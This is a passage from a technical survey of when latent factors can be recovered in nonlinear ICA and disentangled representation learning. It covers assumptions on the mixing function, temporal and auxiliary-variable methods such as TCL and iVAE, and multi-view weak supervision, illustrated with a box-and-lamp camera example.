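where J and H contain the decoder's first and second derivatives and the expectation is over the encoder's distribution. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between columns. A diagonal covariance can be optimal only if the off-diagonal entries on the right cancel, but they need to cancel only on average, and the two terms can cancel each other. Allen suggests that this looseness explains why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. A larger β widens the encoder's distributions, which spreads the pressure towards orthogonality over more of the latent space.

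### When the alignment fails

Orthogonal columns in the decoder help recover the true factors only if those factors also have orthogonal effects. Suppose that in the Darmois example, where the two sensors measure x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, distance and brightness are independent standard Gaussians. The columns of the true mixing matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A linear VAE with a diagonal posterior learns the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance in the data. Its latents are 0.53z₁ + 0.85z₂ and 0.85z₁ − 0.53z₂, up to order and sign. Under Allen's definition, these components are the generative factors, because Gaussian data contain no evidence for any others. The definition is a sensible account of what the data can reveal, but each latent mixes distance and brightness, so the robot's engineers still can't read off the distance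 to the box.

Alignment also fails when two factors have orthogonal effects of equal strength, as the horizontal and vertical positions of a round ball might. Rotating two perpendicular columns of equal length gives another such pair, so the VAE's objective does not favor the true pair.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed how fragile the effect can be. They took the most entangled and the most disentangled of several β-VAE runs and trained a network to add a faint pattern to every image. The pattern left the true factors unchanged but made the entangled latents easier to decode and the disentangled ones harder. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's average mutual information gap fell from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder. Random noise of the same maximum size did no harm, and a non-VAE method that uses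 the order of images in time was unaffected by the pattern. The high scores on the original images thus depended on the factors happening to align with the local directions of greatest variance.

### Maps that preserve distances or angles

The restrictions that follow are assumptions about the true mixing function. The strictest is local isometry, which means that a small step in the factors always produces a change of the same size in the image. Bending a sheet of paper into a tube is a local isometry, because lengths measured along the paper do not change. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) prove in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that independent factors can be recovered if the mixing function is a local isometry and the factors are non-Gaussian.

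This is because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues prove, a local isometry between spaces of equal dimension must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. If two isometric models produce the same images, the map from one set of latents to the other is such an isometry. The nonlinear problem therefore reduces to finding a rotation, which linear ICA can do. Horan and colleagues found that a spectral method built on these two assumptions consistently recovered the factors on many surfaces, while baseline autoencoders did not.

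Isometry is easy to violate because it depends on how a factor is measured. If equal changes in the box's distance across the floor change the image by equal amounts, then equal changes in the square of that distance do not. However, *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) shows that if the mixing is close to a local isometry, the factors can still be recovered up to a linear map and small errors.

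Conformal maps preserve angles but not necessarily lengths. At each point, the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal and equally long, but that length can vary from point to point. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that if the mixing is conformal and there are three or more independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, the factors can be recovered up to order, sign, shifts and one common scale. With two factors, it is enough for each to have a bounded range and a density that is neither zero nor infinite within it. They also extend the result for three or more factors to maps that first stretch each factor separately, so it no longer depends on the units in which each factor is measured. Because this stretching could make the factors Gaussian, the extended theorem must exclude observations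 that a conformal map could have produced from two or more Gaussian factors.

Assuming that the mixing function preserves volume is not enough to identify the latent variables. Turning each ring of a disc by a different angle also preserves volume, and it gives different latent variables that fit the data equally well. Buchholz and colleagues construct similar alternatives for smooth densities that are not uniform. They compare conformal maps to moving a solid, which can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to stirring a fluid.

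### Orthogonal influences

Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the columns orthogonal but lets them differ in length. The motivation is causal. If the way each factor affects the image is determined separately, these effects should not be tuned to one another. In a room full of conversations, for instance, speakers do not normally choose their positions to suit each other or the microphones. In many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) proves a version of this for mixing functions whose columns have random directions.

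Gresele and colleagues measure violations with a contrast,

Σ_i log ‖∂g/∂z_i‖ − log |det J|,

averaged over scenes. It is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise, and neither relabelling the factors nor stretching each one separately changes it. They prove that Darmois's construction always has a positive contrast if the observed variables are dependent. For conformal mixing, the rotated-Gaussian rival does too, unless the rotation merely swaps the non-Gaussian factors with others. In simulations with 1,000 random conformal mixings of two factors, every Darmois solution that they learned had a contrast clearly above zero. Penalising the contrast during training also improved recovery of five and seven factors.

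Excluding two families of rivals still leaves others. Suppose a ball's position on a field follows a round Gaussian distribution. The coordinates x and y are independent, and so are the ball's distance from the centre and its direction. Both descriptions also have orthogonal columns, because moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the centre. We therefore can't use orthogonality and independence to identify the true pair. Buchholz and colleagues construct rivals of this kind for every smooth distribution that looks the same from all directions.

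The 2022 paper treats such cases as exceptional and proves a weaker guarantee for orthogonal maps in general. If we know the mixing function near the extremes of the factors' ranges, we cannot gradually change it elsewhere into another solution that fits the data equally well while keeping the Jacobian's columns orthogonal. Solutions that gradual change cannot reach could still exist, and the paper leaves full identifiability as a conjecture.

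*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves full component-wise identifiability under further conditions. For independent factors, at most one may be Gaussian, and the mixing function must be analytic, so that its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. The function must also remain well behaved up to the edges of the factors' ranges. Polar coordinates fail this condition because changing the angle has no effect at the centre. Finally, any interaction between factors must already show up when they vary one at a time.

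For dependent factors, the paper replaces independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values can occur. On a rectangular field, this favours x and y over distance and direction, because the maximum distance from the centre depends on the direction. On a round field it would not favour them, because the range of x depends on y. The choice of coordinates therefore depends on the shape of the field, which seems to me a weak reason to call one description true.

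### Restricting which observations each factor affects

Another approach assumes that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. Zheng, Ng and Zhang introduced a condition of this kind, called structural sparsity, in 2022. It requires that, for each factor, there is a set of observed variables that have only that factor in common. The learner then looks for independent latents that have as few dependencies as possible with the observed variables. The goal of such proofs, including the one in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023), is to show that the Jacobian between learned and true factors has only one non-zero entry in each relevant row, which is component-wise recovery.

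The sensors x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂ violate the condition because the only sensor that responds to distance (z₁) also responds to brightness (z₂). Together they have three dependencies on the factors. If the factors are Gaussian, the rotated latents w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent, and they also give three dependencies, since x₁ = √2 w₁ and x₂ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Adding an ultrasonic sensor that measures only distance, x₃ = z₁, makes it possible to distinguish the true factors by counting dependencies. The true factors now give four, and every rotation that mixes them gives at least five.

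Kivva and co-authors, also in 2022, studied piecewise-linear mixing with latents drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, as when the box usually stands near one of several marks on the floor. Wherever the mixing function is linear, the observations locally follow a Gaussian mixture too, and its density in one small region determines the whole mixture. Two models that fit must therefore agree up to a linear map, which is called linear identifiability. With a single Gaussian cluster, any rotation of the latents is still possible. The assumption of piecewise-linear mixing is convenient for decoders because many neural networks compute such functions, but that is not evidence that a room behaves the same way.

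Additive decoders build an image as a sum of images, one for each group of factors, such as the position and colour of one object. If the objects' effects are varied enough, fitting such a decoder recovers each group as a block. *Mechanistic Independence* puts this result in the same framework as orthogonality and some of the sparsity conditions. Addition fails when one object hides part of another, because the pixels where they overlap show only the object in front. Allen notes that his conditions allow changes of scale or colour that an additive decoder does not.

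### Recovering less

One can also settle for recovering the factors coarsely instead of restricting the mixing function further. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) allow any smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, and do not assume that the factors are independent. They rely on sudden jumps in the density of the factors, which no such function can create or remove.

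Suppose a barrier makes boxes much rarer beyond three metres, whatever the lighting, and a dimmer makes brightness settings above one half much rarer, wherever the box stands. In a plot of distance against brightness, the density of scenes jumps across two straight lines, which divide the plot into four cells. The mixing function bends these lines but doesn't remove the jumps. If the jumps form a suitable grid, an encoder that straightens the lines will place each scene in the correct cell, up to the order and direction of the axes. The encoder then recovers whether the box is near or far and whether the room is dim or bright, but it may still mix distance and brightness within each cell.

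This method can't use a smooth density, such as a Gaussian, because it has no jumps. The method also fails if the distance at which the density jumps changes as the room brightens, because the line formed by the jumps is then no longer parallel to an axis. With finite data, it is also hard to tell a jump from a steep slope.

Discrete factors leave less room for ambiguity because a finite set of values can't be continuously stretched or twisted, but they can still be mixed. If the lamp is on or off and the box is near or far, independently and each with probability one half, then "the lamp is on exactly when the box is near" is also a fair coin flip, and it is independent of the box's position. Ruling out this latent requires some assumption about the observations.

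*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) uses a sparse graph that links each observed variable to only a few latents. In the rival description, a ceiling light sensor that responds only to the lamp would depend on both latents. The paper builds on results by Lee and Gu from 2024 and 2025, in which discrete latents are identifiable up to relabelling even when the measurements are highly nonlinear, and adds causal influences among the latents. For almost all parameter values, observational data alone determine the distribution of the latents, their links to the observations and the causal graph, up to relabelling.

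The model requires the observed variables to be independent of one another given the latents, and to follow known families of distributions. These conditions suit educational tests, one of the paper's applications, where each question depends on a few skills that a student has or has not mastered. The procedure for learning the graph returns a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so with only two latents it would not determine the direction of the arrow between them.

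### A camera in a room

To compare the conditions, we can write the image of a box under a single lamp as x = b · r(d), where b is the brightness, d is the distance and r(d) is the image at unit brightness. The columns of the Jacobian are r(d) for brightness and b · r′(d) for distance. Their dot product is

b · r(d) · r′(d) = (b/2) · d/dd ‖r(d)‖².

The columns are therefore orthogonal only if moving the box leaves the sum of squared pixel values unchanged. The sum stays the same when a box slides sideways in front of a plain wall, but it falls when a white box moves away from the camera, because the box covers fewer pixels.

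| Condition on the mixing function | One moving box under one lamp | One plain box partly hiding another, in fixed light |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | Fails: movement changes the image less in a dim room | Fails: the rear box has less effect when less of it is visible |
| Conformal, after stretching each factor | Holds for sideways movement, fails when the box recedes | Fails, for the same reason |
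| Orthogonal columns | Holds for sideways movement, nearly holds when the box recedes | Nearly holds: the boxes' visible edges share few pixels |
| Structural sparsity | Fails: every pixel that responds to the box also responds to the lamp | Holds if each box reaches some pixels that the other never does |
| Additive decoder | Fails: brightness multiplies the image | Fails where the boxes overlap |

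The orthogonality assumption comes closest. If a white box fills a quarter of a 100 by 100 pixel image and the wall is a tenth as bright, only the pixels along the box's edges change as it recedes, so the two Jacobian columns are within about nine degrees of perpendicular. At ten times the resolution in each direction, they are within three degrees. However, the identifiability theorems assume exact orthogonality, and Buchholz and colleagues leave the approximate case to future work. The 2026 theorem also requires an analytic mixing function, and the function is not analytic where a sharp edge crosses a pixel.

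Piecewise-linear mixing can only approximate the product of brightness and reflected light. The lamp is again a problem for discrete latents with a sparse graph, since it affects every pixel. Quantised recovery can handle both lighting and partial occlusion if the mixing function stays smooth and invertible, but it needs the jumps in density, which a room may not have.

If the front box hides the rear one completely, the rear box's position no longer affects the image. The mixing function is then not invertible, and no restriction on its shape makes it possible to recover the position from that image. An earlier frame or a second camera might still show where the rear box is.

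## What do time and side information make recoverable?

A video contains more information than the same frames in shuffled order because it also gives the time of each frame and the frame before it. Both can help separate the true factors, even when the mixing function g can be any smooth, invertible function.

Suppose a camera films the box for a day. At any given time, the box's distance z₁ from the camera and the room's brightness z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero. In the morning, distance has a variance of 1, and passing clouds give brightness a variance of 4. In the afternoon, the sky clears and people start moving the box, so the two variances swap. The rotated latents (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are uncorrelated over the whole day, but their correlation is −0.6 in the morning and +0.6 in the afternoon. An encoder whose latents must be independent within each half of the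 day therefore cannot output the rotated pair.

The time of day is an example of an auxiliary variable u, which the learner observes along with the image. (It has nothing to do with the noise terms u₁ and u₂ of a structural causal model.) The n factors need to be independent only once we know u:

p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) · … · p_n(z_n | u).

Over the whole day, distance and brightness are dependent, because unusual distances are more likely in the afternoon, when brightness varies little. The variable u could be a label, a robot's action or the previous frame instead of the time. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns a single distribution of factors. Here, an alternative model must reproduce the images for every value of u with the same mixing function, which is much harder.

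### Guessing when an image was taken

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) used this idea to give the first general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA. Its method, time-contrastive learning (TCL), cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to compute features h(x) from which a linear classifier predicts each data point's segment.

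To guess as well as possible, the classifier must know how much more likely an image x is in segment τ than in segment 1. If the segments are equally long, the best classifier therefore satisfies

w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x),

where w_τ and b_τ are its weights for segment τ. In the simplest version of the model, the log-density of factor i in segment τ is λ_i(τ)q(z_i) plus a constant. For a Gaussian with changing variance, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is one over the variance. The mixing function adds the logarithm of a Jacobian determinant to log p_τ(x), but it adds the same term to log p₁(x), so the two cancel. What remains on the right is a weighted sum of the q(z_i), with weights λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1), plus a constant.

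If these weights vary enough across segments, the features must be an invertible linear map of q(z₁), …, q(z_n). Linear ICA can then separate the q(z_i), because they have an upper limit and so cannot be Gaussian. For factors with changing variance, q gives only the size of each deviation from the mean, but the proof shows that the invertibility of g also determines the sign, up to one overall sign flip per factor.

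In simulations with 20 factors, TCL recovered the q(z_i) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the other methods failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing became more nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained TCL on magnetic recordings of nine people's brains at rest. Its features were better than those of competing methods at predicting whether the same people, in other sessions, were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus. This is evidence that the features are useful, but not that they match the true factors of brain activity, which are unknown.

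For the weights to vary enough, the factors' variances must not all rise and fall together. Footage from an office camera could easily violate this requirement, because people move boxes and switch lamps on and off by day, and nothing changes at night. If the variances for the boxes and lamps always change by the same ratio, rotating the latents still leaves them independent in every segment, however many segments there are.

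The mixing function must also stay the same, or the Jacobian terms don't cancel. A camera that adjusts its exposure in the evening would break this assumption. The brain recordings had a similar problem. A single classifier trained to distinguish segments from every session mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions, so Hyvärinen and Morioka gave each session its own classifier on top of the shared features.

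### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the argument to a VAE, calling the result an identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Unlike the prior of an ordinary VAE, the prior of an iVAE depends on u:

p(z | u) = ∏_i [Q_i(z_i)/Z_i(u)] · exp[T_i1(z_i)λ_i1(u) + … + T_ik(z_i)λ_ik(u)].

This is a conditional exponential family. The functions T_ij specify which features of a factor's distribution can change, and the coefficients λ_ij(u) specify how those features change with u. Q_i is a fixed function, and Z_i(u) makes the density integrate to one. If only the variance of a Gaussian changes, k = 1 and T(z) = z². If its mean changes too, k = 2 and the functions are z and z².

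The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u, one more than the total number of coefficients. These values, u⁰, …, uⁿᵏ, must make the vectors λ(u¹) − λ(u⁰), …, λ(uⁿᵏ) − λ(u⁰) linearly independent. Two factors with changing variances therefore require three values of u, and ten factors with changing means and variances require 21.

Khemakhem and colleagues give an example of the smallest case, with two zero-mean Gaussian factors whose variances are u and u². Take u = 1, 2 and 4, so the variances are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 16). For each value of u,

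log p(x | u) = log |det J(x)| − z₁²/(2u) − z₂²/(2u²) + a constant that depends on u,

where J is the Jacobian of the inverse of g. Subtracting the equation for u = 1 from the other two removes the Jacobian term:

log p(x | 2) − log p(x | 1) = (1/4)z₁² + (3/8)z₂² + constant,

log p(x | 4) − log p(x | 1) = (3/8)z₁² + (15/32)z₂² + constant.

The left-hand sides depend only on the images, so with unlimited data a learner could work them out. A learner that also knew the variances could solve the two equations for z₁² and z₂². In practice it doesn't know them, and a rival model with latents ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ could assume different variances. However, the rival must give the same left-hand sides, so its squared latents satisfy two equations of the same form. Combining the two pairs of equations gives

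z₁² = aẑ₁² + bẑ₂² + c

for some constants a, b and c, and a similar equation for z₂². With only two values of u, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and this step would fail.

The remaining linear mixture is also impossible here. There are infinitely many scenes with z₁ = 0, one for each brightness. The right-hand side must be zero in all of them, and it can never be negative. If a and b were both positive, it would be zero at more than one point only if it were negative elsewhere. If they had opposite signs, it would be negative somewhere. So one of them must be zero, which makes z₁ a multiple of a single learned latent.

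The general proof follows the same steps. It also allows independent noise in the observations, because two models with the same noise can match on the noisy images only if they match on the noiseless ones. The proof first shows that an invertible linear map relates the T_ij of the two models. Under mild smoothness conditions, it then gives component-wise recovery if k is at least 2. If k = 1, T must not be monotonic for this recovery to hold.

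This last condition excludes an important case, in which only the means of the latents change. Suppose that each day somebody puts the box near a different mark on the floor and turns the lamp to a different setting, but the Gaussian spread around these averages stays the same. Then T(z) = z, which is monotonic. If the box and lamp have equal spreads, rotated latents are also independent each day, with rotated means. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no number of days can remove this ambiguity.

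In simulations with five factors and 40 segments, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods did poorly. The iVAE also worked on data designed to make TCL fail, in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, so TCL's classifier could succeed without separating the factors. A later correction withdrew the paper's claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error.

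A label such as "indoors" or "outdoors" has too few values for most scenes. A camera's number is a bad choice of u because different cameras have different mixing functions. The most common violation is probably that the factors affect one another. In the scene where the box blocks daylight from a window, an iVAE would recover the independent noise terms instead of distance and brightness. When the variables are observed, Khemakhem and colleagues use this to find the direction of causation. They recover the noise terms and test which of them each variable depends on.

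### Using the previous frame

TCL requires the factors' distributions to change over time. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) drops this requirement and assumes instead that each factor depends on its own past. Its method, permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), trains a network to distinguish short stretches of the real recording from stretches whose time points have been shuffled. To succeed, the network must learn how consecutive values depend on each other.

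*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* treats time-contrastive learning (TCL) and permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) as versions of one task. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of an observation x and its auxiliary variable u from pairs in which u comes from another data point. In TCL, u is the time segment, and in PCL it is the previous observation. The network scores each pair with a sum of terms, each of which depends on u and only one learned latent. This matches the assumption that the factors are independent given u.

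For PCL to recover individual factors, the dependence on the past must be strong and must differ from that of a Gaussian process. Suppose distance and brightness both follow

z_t = 0.9 z_{t−1} + Gaussian noise,

with the same noise variance. Rotating the latents in every frame gives two new series that follow the same equation and are also independent of each other. The previous frame therefore doesn't reveal the rotation. For Gaussian factors, PCL undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) corrects the original definition of which sources are too close to Gaussian and proves identifiability for a wider class.

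PCL would learn little from photographs taken once a week, because the factors in one picture might be almost independent of those in the previous one. In ordinary video, objects often stay nearly still and then move suddenly, and the proof does not cover such abrupt changes.

### Sparse changes between frames

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured how objects move in YouTube videos and in street scenes, some of them filmed from cars. From more than 300,000 pairs of object outlines, they calculated the changes in horizontal position, vertical position and size. They then fitted a density proportional to

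exp(−λ|z_t − z_{t−1}|^α)

to each kind of change. A Gaussian has α = 2, and smaller values mean more tiny changes and more occasional large jumps. The fitted values were between 0.44 and 0.69.

They prove that the factors can be recovered up to order and sign if they are independent Gaussians in the first frame and each then changes independently according to this density with α below 2. The mixing function can be any injective function that is differentiable almost everywhere. The proof uses the fact that two models that fit equally well must assign the same probability to each change. Suppose the box moves by one unit and the brightness stays the same. With α = 1, the exponent contains |1| + |0| = 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both latents change by about 0.71 and the sum becomes 1.41, so the rotated model assigns too low a probability to this common kind of change. With α = 2, the changes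 are squared and the sum is 1 both before and after the rotation (0.5 + 0.5 after), so the rotation cannot be detected from Gaussian changes.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows α and λ exactly, but Klindt and colleagues built their VAE, SlowVAE, with α = 1 and the same λ for every dataset. On pedestrian outlines taken from video, with an average of 0.15 seconds between frames, SlowVAE reached an MCC of 0.80, compared with 0.59 for PCL. On simple shapes that moved like the objects in the YouTube videos, it scored 0.49 and PCL scored 0.52.

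The researchers also replaced SlowVAE's sparse changes with Gaussian ones, testing six regularisation strengths. On the dSprites shapes, the MCC fell from 0.70 to at most 0.52, as the theory predicts. On the pedestrian outlines, however, one Gaussian version scored 0.78 and the others between 0.61 and 0.74. Sparse changes therefore seem to explain only part of the good result on real outlines.

Real video violates several of the assumptions. When a pedestrian walks towards the camera, size and vertical position change together, and Klindt and colleagues found such dependencies in both sets of videos. Removing them by shuffling the changes did not significantly improve recovery on the continuous version of the moving shapes, so they may matter less than the theorem suggests. An object that passes behind another makes the mixing function non-invertible. A swinging pendulum or a conveyor belt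 moves all the time, so its changes aren't sparse.

### Sparse influences

Changes can also be sparse in that each factor or action directly influences only a few factors. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, describe a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. A remote control steers the robot, which can bump into the tree or kick the ball, and the ball can bounce off the tree. Nothing moves the tree, and the remote control has no direct effect on the ball.

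Their method learns the latents together with a graph, which has arrows to each latent from the past latents and actions that influence it. The latents must be independent of each other given the past and the actions, and their distributions must belong to an exponential family. If the past and the actions cause enough variation, the latents can be identified up to a linear transformation, by the argument used for the iVAE. Among the models that fit, the method favors the one whose graph has the fewest arrows.

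Suppose one motor moves the box and another turns the dimmer. The true factors need only two arrows from the actions. After a rotation, each motor affects both latents, which takes four arrows, so the method rejects the rotated model. This criterion depends only on what affects each factor, so unlike structural sparsity of the mixing function, it still works when the lamp affects every pixel.

The sparsest model can also be wrong. Suppose a single lever moves the box away and dims the lamp, and both factors then drift back to their averages at the same rate with the same Gaussian noise. The true model has two arrows from the lever, but a rotated model can have only one, with one latent that follows the lever and another that the lever doesn't affect. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require the true graph to satisfy a condition that excludes such cases.

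*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) removes the exponential-family assumption and covers graphs that allow only partial recovery. The theory predicts from the graph which factors will remain mixed. It still requires the factors to be independent given the past and the actions. The experiments used synthetic data.

Both versions would have difficulty with a camera mounted on a moving robot if the factors are the objects' positions in the picture, because every step the robot takes changes all of them. A low frame rate also causes problems. If the robot kicks the ball into a second ball between two frames, the balls' new positions can depend on each other in ways that the previous frame doesn't explain.

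### Telling the learner about interventions

Lippe et al. introduced CITRIS in 2022 for recordings in which somebody intervenes on the factors. With each frame, the learner receives a list of the factors targeted, but not their new values. CITRIS divides the latents into one group per factor, plus a leftover group. Given the previous frame, each factor's group may depend only on whether its own factor was a target.

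A factor in CITRIS can have several dimensions, such as the two coordinates of the box's position. CITRIS recovers the part of the factor that the interventions affect, as a block. If people only slide the box sideways, the guarantee covers its sideways position but not its depth.

CITRIS cannot separate two factors that are always targeted together, as when one switch resets both the box and the lamp. It also assumes that factors affect one another only from one frame to the next. A box in front of a window violates this because it blocks the daylight in the same frame. A more basic obstacle is that few recordings outside a laboratory come with a list of what people changed.

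BISCUIT, which the same group introduced in 2023, replaces the list with an observed action, such as the position of a robot's arm. The learner has to work out which factors the action affects. The main assumption is that each factor has two ways of evolving, one when the robot interacts with it and one when it doesn't. The action and the previous state determine which applies. If every factor has a distinct pattern of interactions and the effects of those interactions vary enough, BISCUIT recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each. It also learns which actions affect which factors.

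A robot that pushes a box with varying force would violate the main assumption, because the effect of the push would vary in degree. If the arm always touched two objects at once, the patterns would not be distinct.

### Instructions and pretrained models

Words can also serve as side information. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, train a world model on tasks such as "push ball" and "push puck". They assume that each part of the instruction, such as the verb or the object, directly controls its own group of latents. They prove that a group of m latents can be recovered as a block if that part of the instruction takes at least m + 1 values with sufficiently different effects. A group of three latents for the object would need at least four objects.

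The theorem doesn't need an exponential family because the goal is only to recover blocks. In practice, Wang and Huang found that a weak language signal makes the groups hard to separate, so they added a training term that ties each group to its own part of the instruction. An instruction like "push gently" could violate the assumption if "gently" changes both how the robot moves and how the object responds.

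*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* applies the older methods to a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It keeps the model's weights fixed and uses TCL, or its generalisation to other auxiliary variables, to train a small network that maps the model's internal representation of each frame to a few latents. If the representation is a smooth, injective function of the true state, it can replace the image in the earlier theorems, and their guarantees still hold. Once each latent matches one factor, further assumptions also allow the method to recover which factors influence which others in the next frame.

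The 2026 experiments used videos of three simulated systems. The table compares the TCL version with an iVAE. R² comes from a nonlinear regression on all the latents, and the graph score (F1) is 1 when the method finds every true influence and no false ones.

| Simulated system | TCL: MCC | TCL: R² | TCL: graph | iVAE: MCC | iVAE: R² | iVAE: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
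| Robotics scenes | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Although R² is close to 1, the TCL version's MCC stays below 0.7, so the component-wise guarantee did not hold closely in practice. The graph scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because the researchers first aligned the latents with the known state variables and gave each method the number of influences each variable has.

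They also tested whether the latents could predict how the walking robot responds to commands. For a command to walk backwards, the predicted change in speed had the right direction and a similar trend over time but was too small. A model trained on the true state generally predicted the robot's immediate response more closely.

The assumption that the representation is an injective function of the state would often fail for real recordings. A single frame may show where a falling object is, but usually not how fast it is moving. If the state includes speed, two different states can produce the same frame, and a map that takes one frame as input must give both states the same representation.

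## What do paired and multiple views make recoverable?

A second frame taken a moment later usually shows how fast an object is falling. A second observation can also help separate factors already visible in one image, because the latents for the two observations must be related in a known way.

Researchers call each observation of a scene a view, and the identifiability guarantees depend on how the views are related. Two sensors can record one scene at the same moment, so the factors are the same and only the mixing functions differ. One camera can take two photographs that share some factors, such as a box's position, while others have changed. Or someone can photograph a room, intervene on one variable and photograph the room again, so the second image also shows the effects of the change. None of these settings requires labels for the factors.

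### Two sensors on one scene

Adding a second camera doesn't by itself make the latents identifiable. Suppose each camera's images determine distance and brightness exactly. Any other pair of independent latents that fits the first camera's images also fits the second's, because the mixing function can differ between cameras.

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* shows that noise can rule out these rivals. In its simplest model, one sensor mixes independent factors z₁, …, z_d, and the other mixes noisy versions of them, z′₁, …, z′_d. The noise must affect each factor separately, as when the second sensor records the scene a moment later, after the box and the lamp have each drifted a little. Each mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function.

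A network learns to distinguish real pairs of readings from pairs that combine different scenes. The best possible network computes

log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₂) = Σᵢ [log p(z′ᵢ | zᵢ) − log p(z′ᵢ)].

The Jacobian of the second sensor's mixing function appears in both terms on the left and cancels, as it did in time-contrastive learning. The right-hand side is a sum with one term per factor. If the network's score is also a sum in which each term contains one latent of the first view, it can match the right-hand side only when each latent is a function of one factor.

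This last step requires the views to be "sufficiently distinct". The first and second derivatives of log p(z′ᵢ | zᵢ) with respect to z′ᵢ, taken for all d factors, form a vector of 2d numbers. As z′ varies, these vectors must span all 2d dimensions. Additive Gaussian noise does not meet this condition because its second derivatives are constant. With two factors, the vectors span only three of the required four dimensions. If the factors are Gaussian too, a rotation can go undetected, as it could with Gaussian time series. With suitable non-Gaussian noise, however, the theorem covers Gaussian factors.

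If both sensors are noisy, the method recovers only each sensor's noisy version of each factor. The error disappears as the noise in one sensor shrinks to zero. With infinitely many sensors and additive noise of limited variance, the factors can also be recovered up to scale and shift under certain conditions, essentially by averaging out the noise.

### Two photographs that share some factors

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed several kinds of weak supervision, including pairs of images matched on a factor. Their approach needed a record of which factors matched. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that knowing how many factors changed can be enough.

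In one model of paired views, the first image has d independent factors. The second image keeps a random subset of them and draws new values for the other k. Suppose only the position of a box changes between two photographs. One true factor changes, but in a representation that rotates this factor together with another, both latents change. A learning algorithm that is given k = 1 can therefore reject the rotated representation.

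The theorem gives component-wise recovery if k is known and the same for every pair, the factors are continuous, and the mixing function is smooth and invertible. For each factor, there must also be some chance that two randomly drawn sets of shared factors have only that factor in common. For example, suppose a scene varies in distance, brightness and colour, and one of these changes between the two views in each pair. Some pairs share distance and brightness, and others share distance and colour. A latent that stays constant in both kinds of pair can depend only on distance.

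This requirement puts a lower bound on k, the number of factors that change in each pair. Two shared sets of d − k factors that overlap in exactly one contain 2(d − k) − 1 different factors. There are only d factors, so k must be at least (d − 1)/2. With nine factors, at least four would have to change in every pair, although the paper's motivation is that natural changes usually affect only a few. The restriction is probably not essential, because overlaps among more than two shared sets can also isolate a factor.

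In practice, Locatello and colleagues modified the β-VAE. The encoder maps each image in a pair to one Gaussian distribution per latent. For each latent, the method measures the KL divergence between the two images' distributions, and it treats the latents with the smallest divergences as shared. It then replaces both distributions of each shared latent with their average before decoding. An averaged latent has the same distribution for both images, so it can't encode a difference between them. To reconstruct both images well, the model has to use the remaining latents to encode everything that changed between the images.

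When k is unknown, the method sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences and averages every latent whose divergence is below it. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0, the threshold is 2.55 and the first two latents count as shared. The paper's claim that this rule always finds the correct k if the encoder is already disentangled seems too strong. If one factor changes a lot and another only slightly, the divergences might be 0, 1 and 10, and the rule would average the latent that changed slightly.

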